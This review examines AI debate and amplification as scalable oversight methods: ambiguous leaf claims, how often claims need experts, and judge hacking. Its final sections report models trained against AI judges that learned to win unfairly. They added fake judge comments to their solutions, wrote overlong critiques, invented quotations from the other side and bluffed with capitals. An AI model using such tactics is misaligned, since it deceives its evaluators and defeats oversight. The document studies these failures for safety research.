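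In practice, disagreements tend to mix all this with ordinary mistakes. *VERISCORE* (2024) lists why human checkers differed on nine claims. Some checkers had misread a name or missed an indirect connection in the evidence. Some claims were too long, and others said "can" where the evidence said "could".

### Putting the context back

The most direct repair is to add what the claim is missing. Gunjal and Durrett give the example of a claim from a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson, that she won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because a source about another woman of that name could make the claim look true. Adding that she was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF adds too much, because few sources mention all of that, and a judge might reject a true claim because the source doesn't give her birth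 date.

Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose "molecular facts", which contain just enough context to have one meaning. If M is the set of rewritten claims that pin down the meaning, and E(m) is the set of documents that fully support version m, the best version is

the m in M for which |E(m)| is largest

or in other words, the unambiguous version that the most sources would confirm.

The researchers tested this on 726 claims from AI-written biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. An AI model rewrote each claim, and a program checked it against articles about everyone with that name. The program's verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human annotators' verdict and relied on the article about the right person. The researchers also read 25 rewritten claims from each method to see whether they were still ambiguous.

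| Version of the claim | Average length | Right on supported claims | Right on unsupported claims | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added context | 7.6 words | 77.5% | 22.4% | – |
| SAFE's rewriting | 9.9 words | 81.3% | 31.9% | 19 of 25 |
| Simple rewriting | 15.6 words | 84.3% | 33.6% | 7 of 25 |
| Molecular facts | 15.0 words | 81.5% | 38.8% | 6 of 25 |

Every kind of rewriting helped, but the program still got most of the unsupported claims wrong, and about a quarter of the molecular facts remained ambiguous. In a separate test, rewriting added a needless detail to between 1.7 and 9.6 per cent of claims, which could get a true claim rejected. For instance, a source might confirm that an album came out in 2018 but not mention that it was a compilation. The experiment with shared names also covers the easiest kind of ambiguity, since there is a fact about which Dick Hanley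 the author meant, whereas biographical details can't settle what a word like "quickly" means.

Metropolitansky and Larson suggest testing whether a claim has enough context by writing a second version with as much context as possible, checking both, and seeing whether the verdict changes. "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" doesn't name the court, but everyone will find the same one. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if he was speaking only about electric vehicles, a judge could find evidence that he opposes regulation in other areas and wrongly reject the claim. People can tell that this context is missing only after they have looked for evidence.

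### Leaving a claim out, or recording the split

Some claims remain ambiguous even in context, and Metropolitansky and Larson's program, Claimify, discards them. It asks a language model whether a group of readers would probably agree on what a sentence means, given the text around it. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that each company did both or that each did one. If the surrounding text shows that A builds solar panels and B saves water on farms, Claimify keeps the sentence and rewrites it. If the text describes both companies as "environmental pioneers", Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.

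Discarding ambiguous sentences is reasonable for a fact-checker, who can report on the rest. But a debate has only one last claim, and discarding it leaves the main question unanswered. A losing debater could also word a claim ambiguously to get it thrown out. Claimify checks for unclear references and grammar, so a sentence with a vague word like "quickly" can still pass.

Staliunaite and Vlachos (2025), in *Dis2Dis*, propose rewriting an ambiguous claim to state one interpretation that the evidence clearly supports. The result is more informative than a verdict on which people genuinely disagree. Doing this in a debate would be risky, because a debater who could choose the interpretation would choose whichever one helped them win.

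Pavlick and Kwiatkowski would keep the disagreement and pass it on, so that whoever uses the answer can decide what to do about it. Nie and colleagues want researchers to test models against the full spread of human answers. A debate could record that 60 per cent of judges accepted a leaf claim, rather than only that it passed. But we can't tell from the percentage whether the other 40 per cent made a mistake, applied a stricter standard or understood the sentence differently. To find out, we would need something like the written explanations that Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected.

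### What an ambiguous leaf does to a debate

Suppose the main question is whether a 19-year-old can order a beer on holiday in the United States. Alice says yes, and the dispute narrows to the claim that the legal drinking age is 18. She quotes a genuine British source, and Bob quotes a genuine American one. A judge who sees only this claim might think of Britain and side with Alice. That would be correct under British law, but the debate would then give the wrong answer to the main question.

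This ambiguity is easy to fix by showing the judge the claim above the leaf. Only one reading of the leaf supports that claim, so the judge will know which country matters. Ought showed judges isolated leaves, which saves reading time but removes this clue.

Suppose the leaf is "This study has no clear methodological flaw", both debaters describe the flaw accurately, and 60 per cent of qualified judges would call it clear. Each debater is right by one fair standard, and the claim above the leaf, that the review should include the study, doesn't determine which standard to use. Since the debaters already agree about the study, the verdict only settles what most judges mean by "clear". Adding judges would only hide this problem, because a large panel would almost always side with the 60 per cent and make the result look like an established fact.

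Training on such verdicts teaches an AI system to predict how the judges use words. That may be harmless, and even useful if the person asking the question uses the words the same way. It becomes dangerous when a debater can look for words whose popular meaning favours the wrong conclusion. Questions with two fair answers also make an error rate hard to define. UK AISI's proposed limit on how often the judge is wrong assumes each question has a right answer, so designers would have to leave out these questions or count both answers as correct.

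### Fixing definitions first

Defenders of debate can reply that the debaters should agree on what the words mean before they argue about the facts. If Alice and Bob agree that a flaw counts as "clear" when correcting it would reverse the study's main result, the judge has a much better-defined question to answer. Barnes and Christiano proposed letting each debater cross-examine a saved copy of the other, which would stop either side from changing the definition later.

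There is good evidence that clear instructions reduce disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept theirs brief to learn how people read sentences naturally, so their 20 per cent describes judges without agreed definitions. The two annotators who agreed almost perfectly about peer-review claims for Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues had detailed guidelines with worked examples. Practice helps as well. Three annotators working with Metropolitansky and Larson judged whether sentences contained a checkable fact. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one, after they had discussed their differences. For *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of fact-checked claims, when two annotators reached different verdicts, another was asked to add evidence until a new reader would reach one clear verdict, whether or not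 it matched either of the first two.

But this kind of agreement depends on who wrote the rules. In the larger set of 800 peer-review claims, 359 were undetermined when the labels were based on the papers alone, but only 84 were when the labels were based on the authors' discussions with the reviewers. Keeping only factual claims might not help much. A person had to settle disagreements between the labelling models on 41.4 per cent of the claims classed as objective and 38.2 per cent of those classed as subjective.

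A definition can also replace one dispute with another. The debaters may next disagree about whether correcting the flaw "would reverse" the result. That is often progress, because they can rerun the analysis to check. But if the agreed definition is stricter or looser than what the person asking had in mind, the debate will give a correct answer to a different question. The debaters can't decide for that person how much risk is acceptable or how quick is enough.

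The reply works well when a claim leaves out a name, date or place, or uses a word with two distinct meanings. It works less well when the main question itself contains a vague standard. A debate could then end with a conditional answer, such as "Include the study if only flaws that reverse the result count as clear." Metropolitansky and Larson's test suggests how to tell when a conditional answer is necessary. Judges would settle the leaf under each fair reading, and the debate would end with both answers only if the main conclusion changed. This takes one extra judgement for a debate that ends on one leaf with two readings. Amplification could need far more, because ten leaves with two readings each can combine in 1,024 ways.

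## How often the last claim needs specialist knowledge

A claim can be clear and still be too hard for most people to judge. Debate and amplification work best if almost every question breaks down into claims that any careful adult can settle, but nobody seems to have counted how often this happens in real argument trees. Two collections of political fact-checks suggest that, very roughly, one subquestion in eight or nine needs specialist knowledge. The share could be much higher in science and medicine. Passing such claims to specialists helps only if the specialists judge them well. In the most direct test so far, specialists checking reports on their own subjects missed more than a quarter of the errors that researchers had planted.

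### What a leaf can demand of the judge

To settle a leaf claim, a judge may have to look at evidence already provided, look something up, know which source to trust, or use a trained skill. Suppose a debate about whether night work causes heart disease has narrowed to a single study of nurses. The study is invented, but arguments about medical research often depend on claims about studies like it.

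| Leaf claim | What the judge needs |
|---|---|
| The paper reports 20 per cent more heart attacks among nurses who worked nights. | To look at the paper |
| The researchers adjusted for smoking. | To look at the paper |
| The journal has not retracted the paper. | To look it up |
| A second study, which found no difference, is less reliable. | To know which source to trust |
| The adjustment for smoking was adequate. | A trained skill |

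Smoking is a possible confounder. If night nurses smoke more than day nurses, smoking could make night work look harmful when it isn't. Adjusting for smoking means comparing night nurses with day nurses who have similar smoking habits.

A layperson with the paper and a search engine could settle the first three claims. Some political claims need no more expertise than that. *AVeriTeC* includes one that can be settled by looking up four salaries, those of a health commissioner, a governor, the US vice president and the government scientist Anthony Fauci, and comparing them.

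Even checking a claim against a source can take some knowledge. *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the claim was that adding calcium carbonate would raise the pH of a swimming pool, and the source said that adding alkalis does. The human judge accepted the source as complete support, but an automatic checker rejected it, apparently because the source doesn't mention that calcium carbonate is an alkali.

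The last claim in the table looks like a matter for an epidemiologist, but the debaters could split it further. Bob might point out that the questionnaire asked whether each nurse smoked, but not how much. The judge can check that by looking. Bob then says that 60 per cent of the smokers on nights smoked heavily, compared with 40 per cent of the smokers on days, and that heavy smokers have three times as many heart attacks as light smokers. If the judge can look up these figures, the rest is arithmetic:

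(0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 2.2 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 1.22

Among smokers, heavier smoking alone would produce 22 per cent more heart attacks on the night shift, and the researchers' adjustment would not remove any of that excess. A layperson can follow this reasoning, so a claim that first seemed to need an expert may not need one once someone raises a good objection.

A lay judge can't tell whether any other important confounder is missing. No passage in the paper can show that the researchers thought of them all, and only someone who knows the subject will know what to look for. Adjusting for more things isn't always better, either. If night work raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure causes heart attacks, then adjusting for blood pressure hides part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. A layperson who assumes that careful researchers adjust for as much as possible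 would mistake the missing adjustment for a flaw. Alice could explain the mistake, but the judge would then have to decide whether night work really does raise blood pressure, which is another medical question.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged when they proposed debate that sophisticated arguments would depend on concepts the judge can't understand.

### What a search engine can't replace

The best-known measurement of the gap between laypeople and experts comes from GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching. Highly skilled people from outside the field spent over 30 minutes on average on each question, with unrestricted web access, and got 34 per cent right.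 Experts in the field got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent excluding questions they later identified as flawed.

Each question had four options, so random guessing would get about 25 per cent right. If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, the non-experts knew about 12 per cent of the answers and the experts about 53 per cent.

These figures are for whole questions that were deliberately chosen to be hard. They show that a search engine and half an hour can be a poor substitute for training, but they don't measure how often a debate would end on such a question. A good debater might also have split many of the questions into steps that the non-experts could follow.

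Debate has not reliably closed the gap so far. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports mostly negative findings from a 2024 experiment in which Rein had people who had never programmed judge debates between language models about computer code. Non-experts who judged Carro and colleagues' debates about science and technology were still right only 57.6 per cent of the time. Both experiments tested judges on whole questions rather than on the small claims left at the end of a debate.

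### Specialists who judge single claims

Malaviya and colleagues had specialists judge the claims instead. They recruited 484 people in 32 fields, each with formal training and at least three years of work experience. The specialists wrote questions from their own work, such as how to stage and treat a particular cancer of the oesophagus. AI systems answered with citations, and the specialists rated every sentence in the answers to their own questions.

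The specialists rated just over half of the sentences "definitely correct". In many fields, they rated more than 85 per cent at least probably correct, so they often leaned towards accepting a sentence without being sure. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that it is hard to be very confident about a fact in a short time. A sentence could also contain more than one claim, and the specialists had to decide whether every word was right.

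The specialists also rated the sources, which might be the hardest part for a layperson. For about 51 per cent of medical claims, they did not consider the source fully reliable. In one case, an AI system cited a blog comment to support an answer about breast cancer.

These ratings can't show how accurate the specialists were, because there were no independently known answers to check them against. The researchers did label a sample themselves in the two fields they knew, engineering and medicine. On most kinds of rating, they agreed with the specialists over 85 per cent of the time.

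### Errors planted in specialists' own subjects

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured specialists' accuracy by hiding planted claims among ordinary ones. The specialists were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each wrote six research questions on subjects in which they had published as first author. AI research tools answered the questions with long reports, and each specialist chose the three they felt most confident checking.

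The specialists then judged about 40 sentences from each report against the published literature, without AI assistance. They knew that some of the sentences were hidden tests and that they would receive full pay only if they passed. They judged 60.8 per cent of the 143 planted claims correctly. This figure measures accuracy on single sentences, without debate.

Of the planted claims, 120 were false. The researchers had made these by altering real sentences from the reports:

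- A report credited one paper with a finding about antibiotic resistance genes in soil and another paper with a different finding. The altered sentence swapped the two papers.
- A report estimated that about one soil bacterium in 1,000 carries a resistance gene. The altered sentence put it at one in 300.
- A report described perseverance as one of several factors associated with language learners' listening scores. The altered sentence called it the primary factor and said that motivation and age had little influence.

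The other 23 planted claims were true, narrow and backed by a citation.

Because most of the planted claims were false, a person who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84 per cent. The specialists couldn't have known this, since only about two in five of all the sentences they saw were unsupported. But their score of 60.8 per cent therefore mainly reflects how often they missed errors. They got 56 planted claims wrong, and only 23 planted claims were true, so between 33 and 56 of their mistakes were false claims that they accepted. That means they missed between 28 and 47 per cent of the planted errors.

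The same people could have scored much higher on an ordinary report. About 27 per cent of the sentences the researchers had not altered were unsupported. A specialist who accepted every true sentence and missed 47 per cent of the false ones would be right about 87 per cent of the time on a report with that mix of sentences.

The test was also harder than judging a leaf claim, because the specialists had to find the errors themselves. Each item was a sentence in a long report, and one wrong detail made the whole sentence wrong. In a debate, the opponent would say that the report had swapped the two soil papers, and the judge would only have to open them to check. The three altered sentences above take little expertise to reject once someone points to the altered words and the source. When Huang and colleagues later revealed the planted claims and how they had made them, the specialists agreed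 with all but one of the answers.

The specialists also had little time. The whole project took a little over 400 hours of expert work, and the first round took about two-thirds of the time spent on these reports. Even if all 400 hours had gone to the 621 sentences in the test, the specialists would have had about 25 minutes per sentence in that round. Huang and colleagues say that a difficult claim can take hours. The 15 reports, at three per specialist, imply that only five specialists took part, so one person's poor work could have changed the result noticeably.

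Researchers running a pilot study got the impression that expertise is very narrow. A PhD-level specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and made more mistakes when checking a report on retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Retrieval specialists had the same trouble with reports on reinforcement learning. Senior academics were often less alert to fine details than current PhD students. Adding a second checker from a neighbouring subject helped little, because that person tended to defer to the first. If this is typical, a debate that ends on a technical claim needs a specialist in exactly the right subject, and someone has to identify that subject.

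### When specialists reviewed an AI system's verdicts

Huang and colleagues then had the same specialists review verdicts from three AI fact-checkers, each stronger than the last. The first used SmolAgents, a general-purpose tool for building search agents. The other two were versions of the researchers' own system, DeepFact-Eval. When a fact-checker disagreed with the current answer, the specialist compared the reasons on both sides and kept the answer with better evidence. The specialists didn't know how good each system was, and the researchers warned them that both the AI's answers and their own could be wrong.

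| Round | AI system | Sentences that needed work | Planted claims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | None | 621 | 60.8% |
| First review | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| Second review | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | About 86% |
| Third review | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

The researchers also recorded who corrected whom. The next table converts their percentages into numbers of planted claims. The totals match the first review.

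| Before the review | Planted claims | Specialist right after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Specialist wrong, AI right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, AI wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 143 | 115 |

The specialists accepted four-fifths of the AI system's valid corrections and rejected about the same share of its invalid ones. Together they did better than either did alone; the AI system by itself had judged 73 per cent of the planted claims correctly. This suggests that specialists who can't reliably find an error are much better at recognising one when shown it with evidence, which is close to what a judge in a debate has to do.

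The review didn't correct any of the 16 claims that both the specialists and the AI system had got wrong, because it reopened a claim only when the AI system disagreed with the existing answer. Similarly, a false claim survives a debate if nobody objects to it. If the specialists and the AI system had made their mistakes independently, they would have shared about 15, so the overlap was hardly more than chance would predict. That result wouldn't carry over to an AI system trained to exploit a specialist's weaknesses.

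Some of the rise to 90.9 per cent may have come from the specialists rechecking their answers rather than from the AI systems. They returned to the same reports up to three times and spent about half as much time again on the reviews as on their first answers. No comparison group spent that extra time rechecking its answers without AI.

### Mistakes in older expert labels

Huang and colleagues also used DeepFact-Eval to look for mistakes in three older collections of fact-checked claims. They examined only the items where the AI system disagreed with the existing label.

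| Collection | Items tested | Disagreements | What the recheck found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 188 | 29 | In 12 cases, the evidence provided did not support the label. Of the other 17, experts sided with the label in 6 and the AI in 4, and couldn't settle 7. |
| ExpertQA | 200 | 90 | Fourteen sentences were not checkable. In a sample of 30 of the others, experts sided with the AI in 28. |
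| Factcheck-Bench (claims from AI answers) | 200 | 36 | The researchers attributed 32 to wrong labels or unclear claims. |

The ExpertQA result is the most striking, because specialists had supplied the original labels for answers to their own questions. If the sample is typical, about 71 of the 200 labels were wrong. That rate doesn't apply to the whole collection, because the researchers deliberately took half of their 200 sentences from those labelled "definitely incorrect", which are much less common in the full set. The experts who rechecked the sentences could also use AI tools, and may have repeated some of the AI's mistakes. And every label that the researchers found to be wrong made their system look better.

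One SciFact example shows what specialist training adds. The claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labeled true, based on a study in which researchers found no convincing link between common variants of the gene and the disease. The study's abstract also reports that women with a rare CHEK2 mutation had more than twice the odds of breast cancer, although so few women had it that the estimate was very uncertain. A judge has to notice that a result about common variants doesn't cover the whole gene, and to know that other research treats the rare mutation as a real risk. A layperson could notice the gap by reading the abstract carefully, but probably wouldn't know about the other research.

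Another example is the claim that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events. A large study from 2011 supported this. More recent research with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Anyone can find both results with a search engine, but it is hard to decide whether the newer one overrides the older one or measures something slightly different.

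### Claims that specialists can't settle either

Specialists agree much more readily when the evidence is in front of them and bears directly on the claim. For *SciVer* (2025), experts in the relevant field checked claims about a scientific paper against its text, tables and charts, and agreed on 94.0 per cent of the labels. This figure measures agreement, not accuracy, but it suggests that people who know the subject can judge such claims fairly reliably by looking at the evidence.

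In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a much harder task to five clinical experts, all experienced in reviewing medical research. The experts decided whether randomised trials supported health claims taken from Reddit posts, using ten trial summaries that a program had found for each claim. In the last of three rounds, after four hours of meetings to discuss disagreements and refine the instructions, the experts judged the same five claims.

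Five experts each judged five claims, and in 20 of the 25 judgements the expert found no relevant trial. All five experts found none for three of the claims, and the judgements on the other two were evenly split between finding none and finding some. The experts' verdicts agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.12). When they could rely on their own clinical knowledge instead of the trials, they agreed less often than chance would predict. Five claims are too few to give a reliable rate, and kappa tends to be low when one answer is so common.

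In one post, someone asked whether grapefruit interferes with two epilepsy drugs. No trial had tested this, and one might not be feasible. Other claims were too vague, such as a patient's comment that pineapple juice is good for sinus problems, which didn't specify whether the relief should be immediate or gradual. A debater could clarify the wording, but more medical training wouldn't make up for a missing trial. When a debate ends on an untested claim, the judge needs a way to answer that the evidence doesn't settle it.

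### Whether finer questions replace expertise

Splitting a judgement into more detailed questions may not make up for what the judge doesn't know. Han and colleagues tested this by having five AI models score 45 research reports and comparing their scores with those of specialists in each subject.

| What the AI judges received | Correlation with specialists' scores |
|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 0.63 |
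| Broad criteria, such as sound analysis | 0.66 |
| 101 detailed questions as well | 0.64 |
| Specialists' guidance on the topic as well | 0.73 |

The detailed questions didn't help, but the guidance did. For comparison, two specialists' scores had a correlation of 0.81. These scores are for whole reports, and people might respond differently from AI models. The first three correlations are also too close together to rank.

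The guidance listed specific things a good report on the topic should contain, so that a judge could check each one against the report. In the nurse example, an epidemiologist might write that a study of this kind must record how much each person smoked and must not adjust for blood pressure. A layperson could then check both points in the paper. Expertise is still necessary, but one specialist could write guidance for many debates. The guidance won't cover flaws that the specialist didn't foresee.

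### Two indirect counts

The closest thing to a count of final claims that need an expert comes from political fact-checking. The journalists whose work appears in *AVeriTeC* consulted an expert on 27 to 30 per cent of claims. Annotators later broke each claim into about 2.6 questions on average. If each claim that involved an expert contained just one question that needed the expert, about 11 per cent of all questions would need one. The true share could be higher if some claims contained several such questions, or lower if journalists sometimes consulted an expert only for a quotation.

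The annotators were not trained journalists, but they found answers to all but 3 to 4.5 per cent of the questions. They worked from the journalist's article, which showed them what to ask and often linked to the documents, so their success is better evidence that laypeople can follow an expert's research than that they can do it on their own.

In *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) sorted 285 subquestions behind 100 complicated political claims. About two-thirds followed from the wording of the claim, and the rest were implied. For example, a politician said that the stock market crashed when Barack Obama was elected, and the implied question was whether his election had caused the crash. The researchers judged that 38.8 per cent of the implied questions, or about one in eight of all the subquestions, took knowledge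 of the subject to think of.

That figure is only about asking questions. In a debate, the opponent would raise the question about the stock market, so the judge wouldn't need to think of it, but would still have to decide whether an election caused a crash, which a layperson can't look up. Other implied questions are easy to answer once someone asks them. If someone claims that the United States has more gun deaths than any other country, and the opponent objects that it also has a large population, the judge can look up the rate per person.

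Both collections cover claims that journalists thought worth explaining to the general public, so debates about scientific research probably contain more leaves that need a specialist. Even a small share matters for amplification. If one leaf in nine needs a specialist, about 69 per cent of conclusions that depend on ten leaves will need a specialist for at least one of them.

### How to make a direct count

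Researchers could start the count with existing argument trees. Ought's trees about film reviews would show how often the last claim needs specialist knowledge in an easy subject. OpenAI's physics debates would be a harder test. Michael and colleagues note that many of the questions in those debates came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of simple problems with counterintuitive answers. The count should also include new trees about medical and AI research, which are closer to what developers want to use debate for.

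Asking people whether a leaf looks as if it needs an expert would not be enough. The claim about adjusting for smoking looked harder than it was, and people may not notice what they don't know. A better method would be to have different groups settle the same leaves with different amounts of help:

| Who judges | What they can use | If they do as well as specialists, the leaf needs |
|---|---|---|
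| Laypeople | The relevant passage | Looking |
| Laypeople | The passage and the web | Looking up |
| Laypeople | The same, with a specialist's ranking of the sources | Knowing which source to trust |
| Specialists | The passage and the web | A trained skill, if no lay group matches them |

Each leaf would belong to the first row in which laypeople matched the specialists. Leaves on which specialists did no better than chance, or couldn't agree, would need a separate category. Half the leaves should be true and half false, so that nobody could score well by always giving the same answer. The researchers could make the false ones by altering true ones, as Huang and colleagues did, but they should point the judge to the disputed detail, as an opponent in a debate would.

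The study would need about 400 leaves to measure a share of around 20 per cent to within four percentage points, or somewhat more if leaves from the same tree tend to be alike. With ten laypeople per leaf in each of the three lay groups, it would need 12,000 lay judgements. At five minutes each, these would take 1,000 hours, plus the specialists' time.

The researchers should report one figure for all the leaves, which matters for amplification, and another for the leaves on which debates end. The second figure matters for debate, and it could be much higher if dishonest debaters steer towards specialist claims. A cheaper pilot could use the 285 political subquestions, most of which already have a yes-or-no answer based on the fact-checkers' work. Laypeople and political specialists would answer them with web access but without seeing the fact-check, and comparing the two groups' answers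 would show how many of the questions need an expert.

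## Whether debaters can lead judges to the wrong answer

Judges' error rate on ordinary claims is a poor guide to their error rate on claims that a debater has chosen. A liar's argument needs only one false step, and the liar decides where to put it. Suppose a judge would miss the false step in 2 per cent of the arguments a liar could make, even after the opponent objects. A liar who picks an argument at random wins 2 per cent of the time, but one who can first test 50 unrelated arguments on an imitation of the judge has a 64 per cent chance of finding one that works.

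Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of by being right. The evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. In one, people judge debates in which researchers have planted tricks. In the other, researchers train AI systems to win, but the judge is also an AI model. Nobody seems to have tested human judges with AI debaters trained to win.

### Tricks planted in detective stories

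For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, five researchers at Brown University used language models to generate 68 debates about four detective stories. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect the researchers had picked because many readers thought that suspect guilty. The 369 judges had not read the stories. Each read one debate and said who was guilty, so all the results are for judgments on whole questions rather than on small claims.

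Four of the debates, one for each story, contained no deliberate tricks. In the other 64, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four tricks. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Trick | What the treated side did | Shift towards that side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Rearranged its facts to exploit the pull of first impressions | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
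| Fallacies | Used bad logic, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used professional-sounding language that added nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Wrote more and gave an extra reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | – | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The effect of any single trick could be due to chance, but the combined effect is unlikely to be. The 8.6 points are half the difference between debates where one side used a trick and debates where the other side did, so moving the trick from one side to the other changed the verdict in about 17 of 100 debates.

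The tricks also helped the truthful side, so the 8.6-point shift is not a fall in accuracy of that size. If an honest debater would win 60 out of 100 plain debates, a shift of this size would raise that to about 69 when the honest debater used the trick and lower it to about 51 when the liar did. If both used it, the effects might cancel out, but no debate in this experiment had tricks on both sides. That case matters most for training, where copies of one model usually play both sides and can learn the same tricks.

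The way the researchers selected debates probably made the effect larger, so 8.6 points likely overstates what jargon or bad logic does in an ordinary argument. Six AI models judged each treated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the treated side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. However, training also favours tactics that win, and a debater trained on people's verdicts could find tricks that work better on people.

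These judges may also have been easy to sway. They were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second, an average of about 52 per cent, close to guessing. A few technical terms might not sway a judge who had good evidence for one suspect. The longer arguments also gave an extra reason, which might have persuaded even a careful judge, so the effect of length isn't necessarily a bias. With only four stories, peculiarities of the plots could have affected the results.

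The speaking order never changed within a story, so the gap between 63 and 41 per cent may reflect an advantage for whoever speaks first, or the suspect accused first may have looked guiltier.

### Answers that become more convincing but not more correct

The detective experiment shows that tricks can work on people, but not that AI systems would learn them, because the researchers told the models which tricks to use. Evidence that training can teach persuasion goes back to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues of models trained with human ratings. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that such training can reward convincing but factually flawed answers.

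More recent experiments have found the same pattern with AI judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied models trained on their own verdicts, without an answer key. This training assumes that a model's verdict depends on whether the answer is correct, and Zhou argues that this assumption fails. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how quickly and how far it fails.

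Wang trained small language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when a judge, usually a larger model, accepted their answers. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and no opponent argued against the solution. The table shows results for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers). At the start, Wang set each judge's standard so that the judge accepted 80 per cent of correct answers.

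| Judge, with its number of parameters | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Trained model's accuracy, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

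The judges' error rates rose because training changed the answers they saw; the judges themselves stayed the same. Better judges were harder to mislead, but even the best one accepted nearly half of the wrong answers by the end of training. An estimate of that rate made at the start would have been a third as high.

This model failed to improve partly for reasons other than training against a judge. When Wang rewarded it for correct answers instead, its accuracy still didn't clearly rise, though it didn't collapse as it had with the weakest judges. A model three times the size gained about five points when rewarded for correct answers but showed no clear gain with any judge.

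The strongest judge accepted one wrong answer whose only mistake was in addition. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger of the two trained models correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. In a debate, an opponent could point to the sum, and almost any adult would see that it was wrong.

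Debaters can also adapt to what they know about a judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four AI models read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with their own, then chose which side to defend on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They tended to choose the judge's side, but they were more persuasive when they defended their own view. This gives some support to the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth, although the questions had no agreed answers and the judge was an AI model.

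### What happened when Google DeepMind added an opponent

Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent prevents judge hacking. They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed fixed during training. No people judged these debates. Accuracy here means the share of problems for which the trained model's final answer was right.

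In the baseline, the model played Alice, who solved a problem, and the judge decided whether her answer was correct. The judge voted eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a short criticism of the solution before the judge voted. Bob's reward was the share of votes against Alice. Neither player's reward depended on the correct answer.

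Without Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, even though the judge accepted more and more of her answers. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stable accuracy more important than the two extra points. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

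Some of the stability may have come from slower learning. The researchers used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate in the debates, and only about half of the training examples taught Alice to solve problems. Both changes would delay judge hacking even if Bob's criticisms were useless.

Bob did seem to change how Alice behaved, though. In the baseline, she learned to add fake comments from the judge or Bob to her solutions. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained them by 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates, Alice didn't learn to fake comments, although she still skipped steps and sometimes declared that a problem was faulty.

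But Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials with no word limit, his criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is "probably the default result" of debate training unless designers restrict the players. They limited Bob to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the game balanced but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. Bob was also instructed to confirm correct solutions, and he often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end.

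The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob then won by bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, accused her of misreading the question and put his claims in bold or capitals. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary debates with the stronger judge. But she also learned to use capitals and accusations.

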